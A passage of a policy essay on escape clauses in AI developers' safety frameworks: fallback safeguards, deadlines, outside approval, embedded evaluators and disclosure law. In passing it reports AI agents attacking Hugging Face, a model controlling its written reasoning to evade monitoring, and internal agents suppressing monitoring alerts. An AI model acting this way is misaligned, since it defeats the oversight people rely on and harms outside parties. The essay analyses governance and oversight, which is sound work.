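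Events in 2026 support the objection. A list of fallback measures written early that year might well have relied on monitoring a model's written reasoning, but Astra then proved better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A company bound to an old list could waste effort on a measure that no longer worked, or claim it had complied by doing everything on the list.

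However, Anthropic's complaint was about listing the full protections for future levels of ability. Anthropic still uses the old safety levels to describe its current protections. A fallback menu covers a few months and the next safeguard due, so it has less time to become outdated. A developer could also review the menu every six months and treat it as a minimum, adding measures freely but removing one only if its replacement passed a test at least as hard.

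Specifying in advance the test a fallback measure must pass matters more than specifying the technology. Before its DNS incident in September, OpenAI would have appeared to meet a listed requirement for "an isolated network", but a test in which a strong model looked for a way out might have found the error. Practising the fallback early would also help. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework with "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection before a model reaches a red line. A developer could test its fallback measures at the yellow line and replace any that failed before it had to rely on them.

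A fixed list of fallback measures suits weight security well because limits on access, deployment and training runs change slowly, and anyone with the records can check them. Protections against jailbreaks become outdated faster because attackers adapt, so a developer would do better to set a maximum success rate for testers' jailbreak attempts and leave the choice of filters open.

### A clause that combines both

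A clause with a deadline and a fallback menu might read as follows.

> While a required safeguard is missing, the company may continue only if it applies every measure on that safeguard's fallback list, and for no more than 90 days. The period starts when the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, or 30 days after the model became due for full testing, whichever comes first. All models that lack the same safeguard share one period. The company runs the test for each measure before relying on it and every two weeks afterwards. If a measure fails, the company takes the model out of use until the measure passes. The board may renew the permission once, for up to 30 days, and the officers who approved the measures may not vote. When the permission ends, the company takes the model out of use, moves any customers to a weaker model, stores the weights offline and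 trains no model of equal or greater capability until the safeguard is in place. Changes to this clause or the list take effect 90 days after publication and never apply to a period that has already started.

The clause would end the open-ended permission in section 6.2, but a determined company could still evade it. If the company confidently reached the convenient conclusion that its model was below the threshold, the time limit would never start. The 30-day rule wouldn't prevent this because it only addresses slow testing. The company could also declare the full safeguard finished on day 89, so the full standard needs stated tests as much as the substitutes do.

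The tests could be easy, since five days of attacks by a tired internal team would satisfy the wording. The requirement's value depends on who checks that the measures work. The board might also renew out of loyalty to a chief executive who did not vote but had explained to every member the consequences of refusing.

A company could stay outside the clause by keeping its runs just below the computing limit and getting more from each model by giving it more time to reason or better tools. If the policy also had a competitor clause, the company could use that instead, since the deadline applies only to interim measures.

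The last sentence of the clause is meant to prevent a rewrite under pressure. If 90 days' notice had been required, Anthropic would have had to publish its last-minute security amendment for Claude Opus 4 by 21 February 2025, and employees and outsiders could have objected before it took effect. But a company that sees a threshold coming four months ahead could still remove the clause in time. Its board could also vote to abolish the notice period along with the rest of the policy, and no wording in a voluntary policy can prevent that.

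## Outside approval and mandatory public disclosure

The clause at the end of the previous section relies on people inside the company to run the tests honestly and on a board willing to refuse a renewal. Outsiders could help with both, but how much depends on when they get involved. An outsider whose approval is required can stop the developer before it goes ahead. One who reviews the decision afterwards can criticise it and influence the next one. If the developer only has to give notice, outsiders learn that it has used its clause and have to find their own way to respond.

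### What approval, review and notice could have stopped

Anthropic published its May 2025 security amendment eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. Researchers criticised the change, but the launch went ahead. An outside approver could have required the company to meet the old standard or delay the launch. A reviewer reporting a month later might have persuaded Anthropic to restore the protection against insiders, but customers would already have been using the model.

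OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August 2026, with monitoring as one of the main controls. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had needed outside approval to restart, a similar exercise in August might have found such weaknesses before the run resumed. This is a guess, because the monitoring system may have changed in the meantime. Three weeks would have been a small addition to a pause that had already lasted most of August.

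Outside approval works only when someone recognises that there is a decision to make. Nobody at OpenAI proposed letting its agents attack Hugging Face, so a right to veto exceptions would not have prevented the attack. Reviewers and reporters can still investigate events that nobody planned.

### Who approves what under Anthropic's policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If an argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. This is the closest Anthropic comes to outside approval of an escape clause. It is stronger than anything in version 2.2, which only required the two officers to share an interim plan.

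Anthropic did not name anyone to decide when a role is major, so in practice the people making the argument may decide. The approval requirement also applies to the Risk Report, which appears every three to six months, and Anthropic can release a model between reports with only a separate analysis of that model's risks. It is unclear whether the company would then have to wait for approval from the board and the LTBT. Anthropic is not known to have announced any decision that needed their approval.

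When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of going ahead and its own efforts to get regulators to act. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, which is close to the admission METR asked for in 2023.

External review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the redactions go that far. The LTBT can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

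Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks the reviewers to publish comments within 30 days of receiving it. The comments could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the two bodies receive the report. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report but does not require it. The trustees could withhold approval until the comments arrive, and doing so routinely would make their right to request a review much more valuable.

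Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum. METR published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, although Anthropic is not known to have declared any model highly capable. For the February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a version containing five passages it had removed from the public text, and answered more than two dozen questions. These reviews are thorough but slow compared with a product launch. The second review of the August report appeared at least nine weeks after the end of August.

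Anthropic's current policy has no interim-measures clause. Anthropic will generally use later Risk Reports to disclose noteworthy temporary departures from the protections it has described. Each report may omit events from the 30 days before publication, so a departure that began at the start of that period could stay undisclosed for about seven months. A 120-day exception could begin and end in that time.

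### OpenAI's safety committee and legal framework

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation board has some power to approve releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. This is good evidence that approval before release can change a developer's timetable. But the committee's members are directors of the organisation they supervise, and the coalition noted that outsiders lack details of when and why the committee acted.

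OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves outside involvement optional. The company "may" ask independent experts to assess risks, test safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group. It presents material changes to the board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and publishes them with reasons within 30 days of making them.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no competitor clause. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework because of a rival, the *Frontier Governance Framework* would still require it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, but under a document with legal force, so a weak justification could have consequences that it would not have under a voluntary policy.

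### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

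The companies had promised that evaluators would control their own findings. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, partly because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it would approve reports by new firms while they established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

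Anthropic has carried out most of its pledge with one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks in its offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. METR does not automatically see customer data, legally privileged conversations or the design of the models.

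OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine the largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. He pointed out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

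That omission matters most for escape clauses. Suppose an OpenAI employee told an Apollo evaluator that managers had approved a weak substitute for a required safeguard. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The conversation might never happen, because OpenAI approves in advance which staff the evaluators can talk to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Head Topics, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

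Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the deal. This right is a useful safeguard because readers can see which questions went unanswered.

The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI review and publish, but none is known to have the right to stop anything. As a result, an outsider would probably learn fairly quickly if Anthropic ran a model under substitute protections. At OpenAI, an outsider might learn of it if the substitutes affected the particular run or tests under review.

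### What the law would make a developer disclose

None of the four sets of rules below addresses escape clauses by name. A developer must disclose using one only if the use also counts as something the rules cover, such as a change to its framework or a model release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, which may be after the change has taken effect. A company that uses an exception already in its framework is following the framework and has no change to announce. This gives companies a reason to write broad exceptions in advance.

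The Act also requires a report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and other steps it took under its framework. An honest report would probably mention substitute safeguards, though the Act does not specifically require this. For models in internal use, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. The office might learn about an exception from these summaries without the public finding out.

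SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could violate this ban by announcing that its full safeguards were in place while it relied on substitutes, so saying nothing would be safer. The ban matters particularly for Anthropic, which handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Breaking the RSP would not necessarily break the framework that California enforces, but a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53.

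The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

General consumer law may cost developers more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and asked the court to order changes and make the company give up its profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Neither outlet reported a claim under SB 53. If the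 court accepts Bonta's argument, companies could be liable for safety promises that no AI statute requires, including a promise to pause.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first make them acceptable, for example by adding protections or by restricting or withdrawing the model. Measure 4.2 has no exception for interim measures or for careless competitors. However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could decide that the risk is acceptable with interim measures in place.

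The developer would then have to defend that decision to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Developers give the AI Office their framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer also submits a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed. It may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A model still in training would not yet need a report. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn, which makes it the only one of the four laws that clearly lets a regulator impose something like a stop.

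New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form closely follows California's law in requiring developers to publish their frameworks and changes to them, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Using an exception is not itself a safety incident, so the state would learn of it quickly only if one also occurred.

Illinois goes further in checking compliance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reported that SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its rules should find any exception the company has used. But the auditor may conclude only that the company used the exception correctly, which is easy to conclude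 if the exception is vague.

The table shows what a developer would have to disclose if it used an exception already in its policy, without changing the text.

| Rule | Regulator | Public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Possibly, in summaries of risks from internal use | Possibly, in the report on a new model | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets; at release |
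| EU code of practice | In effect yes, for a released model | At most a summary | At release, or up to 15 business days later |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if there is also a safety incident | Possibly, in the report on a new model | Within 72 hours for incidents; at release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the audit | If the audit summary mentions it | After an audit, from 2028 |
| Anthropic RSP v3.4 (voluntary) | No separate duty | Noteworthy departures, in a Risk Report | Up to about seven months later |
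| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, section 4.3 (voluntary) | No separate duty | Yes, for lower safeguards because of a competitor | No deadline |

If a developer has released the model, the AI Office is the regulator most likely to learn of an exception in time to act. The public could wait much longer under all of these rules, and might never find out if the model stays inside the company.

### Too few reviewers, too close to the developers

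The strongest objection to outside approval is that there are few qualified reviewers, and developers have influence over most of them. METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, has staff embedded at Anthropic, is assessing OpenAI and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A mistake or blind spot at METR could therefore affect the oversight of both companies.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that three researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents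 whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

Judging an exception is a much smaller job than auditing a company. The exercise on OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. If a developer used an exception four times a year and each approval took twice as long as that exercise, reviewers would need 48 person-weeks, about a sixth of what six people can work in a year. Specifying the tests in advance, as a fallback menu would, makes the job smaller still. It also partly answers researchers who told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, because it is easier to determine whether a decoy file can leave an isolated network than whether a model will behave well in a million conversations.

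Evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess is harder to fix. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose work Anthropic will fund directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

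A right of approval would increase this pressure, because a refusal would hurt the developer far more than a critical report. In the worked example, the reviewer approved 20% of inadequate packages, and when amending was expensive, the developer paused in the other 80% of cases. If a reviewer anxious about its next contract approved 60%, the developer would pause in only 40%.

The obvious remedy is to stop the developer from choosing or replacing the reviewer who can refuse it approval. A regulator, or the LTBT at Anthropic, could appoint a reviewer for a fixed term and pay it from a levy on all large developers. Anthropic already gives the LTBT a veto over its reviewers and excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. METR's funding also helps, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and does not have to depend on fees from one client. Reviewers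 also need to keep their tests private so that developers cannot prepare for them. MINT Research described a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute. Google DeepMind staff wrote afterwards that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Until a regulator can appoint reviewers, approval by a reviewer the developer chooses is still useful as long as the reviewer can publish its reasons, because a reviewer that publicly approves a bad package risks its reputation with everyone other than the developer.

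### Telling attackers where the gap is

Thieves could use a public notice to time an attack on model weights, which would have been a legitimate reason for Anthropic to delay announcing any interim measures in 2025. The case for delay is weaker for jailbreaks, since people try to bypass a chatbot's filters whether or not the company calls the filters provisional.

Attackers can target reviewers too. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An outside organisation with a list of every developer's unfinished defences would be a tempting target. Evaluators who work on site, with the developer's equipment, reduce that risk because the list stays on the developer's premises.

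Delayed or redacted disclosure serves the public better than none. A developer could tell the regulator immediately and in confidence, then announce within a month that it was using an exception for a named threshold, without saying which control was missing. It would publish the details once the safeguard was in place. SB 53 already lets companies redact material to protect security or trade secrets, and Anthropic discloses where it has redacted a Risk Report. METR (2026) read the unredacted text when it reviewed the report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, so it could judge the redactions as well as the argument. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix a problem before publication.

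The delay needs an end date that the developer does not control. Otherwise, a company that never finished its safeguard would never have to publish. The clause in the previous section allows substitutes for at most 120 days, and the full notice could be due by the end of that period. If the safeguard is still missing then, the model should be offline, so publication exposes much less.

### Emergencies that cannot wait for approval

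A 37-day review is too slow for a decision that has to be made in an afternoon, but a developer never needs permission to stop, and few reasons to go ahead are that urgent. Losing customers to a rival for a month is expensive but is not an emergency. The plausible emergencies are a sudden withdrawal that would endanger people who depend on the model, and an attack already under way that a government needs the model to defend against.

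For those cases, the developer could act first and seek approval within a fixed number of days. Similarly, under American surveillance law, the attorney general may authorise urgent foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. An AI developer might have 14 days to obtain the reviewer's approval before it had to wind the model down. As with the sunset deadline, no reply from the reviewer should count as a refusal.

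Approval after the fact suits only steps that a developer can reverse. For example, a developer that has kept a model running for a hospital can switch the model off if approval is refused. But a refusal two weeks later would be too late to recover weights that the developer had published or that thieves had copied while security was weak. Developers should therefore need approval before they publish weights or train a stronger model under unfinished security, whatever the circumstances.

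A party can also avoid a deadline by disputing what the rule covers. The United States' War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that its operations did not amount to "hostilities" and continued past the limit. A developer could similarly call a commercial launch a defensive necessity, so an emergency rule should list narrowly defined emergencies and let the reviewer decide whether one exists.

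### Whether publicity would discourage honesty

Public disclosure, like strict outside review, discourages developers from using an exception. A developer may be tempted to conclude instead that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are finished. A developer that openly admits to using substitute measures would then look worse than one that quietly lowered its standards.

Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cited the company's own report that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In response, a lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise publishing less. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of poor safeguards and deceptive promises, and a company should not escape such claims just because it disclosed part of the evidence.

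American pilots who report an inadvertent, non-criminal violation to a NASA-run programme within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, though the regulator may still record the violation. To encourage early notice, a law could similarly reduce penalties for a developer that promptly and accurately reports an exception, while leaving it fully liable for harm and for false statements.

It would also help to treat developers that use an exception and those that do not more alike. If every developer had to publish its threshold decisions, with the evidence and any doubts, a company could not avoid scrutiny by concluding that its model was safe. Anthropic already publishes some of this information in its Risk Reports. A reviewer with access to the underlying tests could also ask why a company had not needed its exception, which is at least as useful as asking why another company had.

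Lawmakers in California and New York could close much of the disclosure gap with a small change, by treating the use of an exception like a change to the framework. The developer would have to publish within 30 days that it had used the exception and why, with redactions where security required them. A broad exception would then no longer have an advantage over an open amendment. The notice could still arrive after the model had been released, so for the most dangerous thresholds the law would also have to require outside approval.
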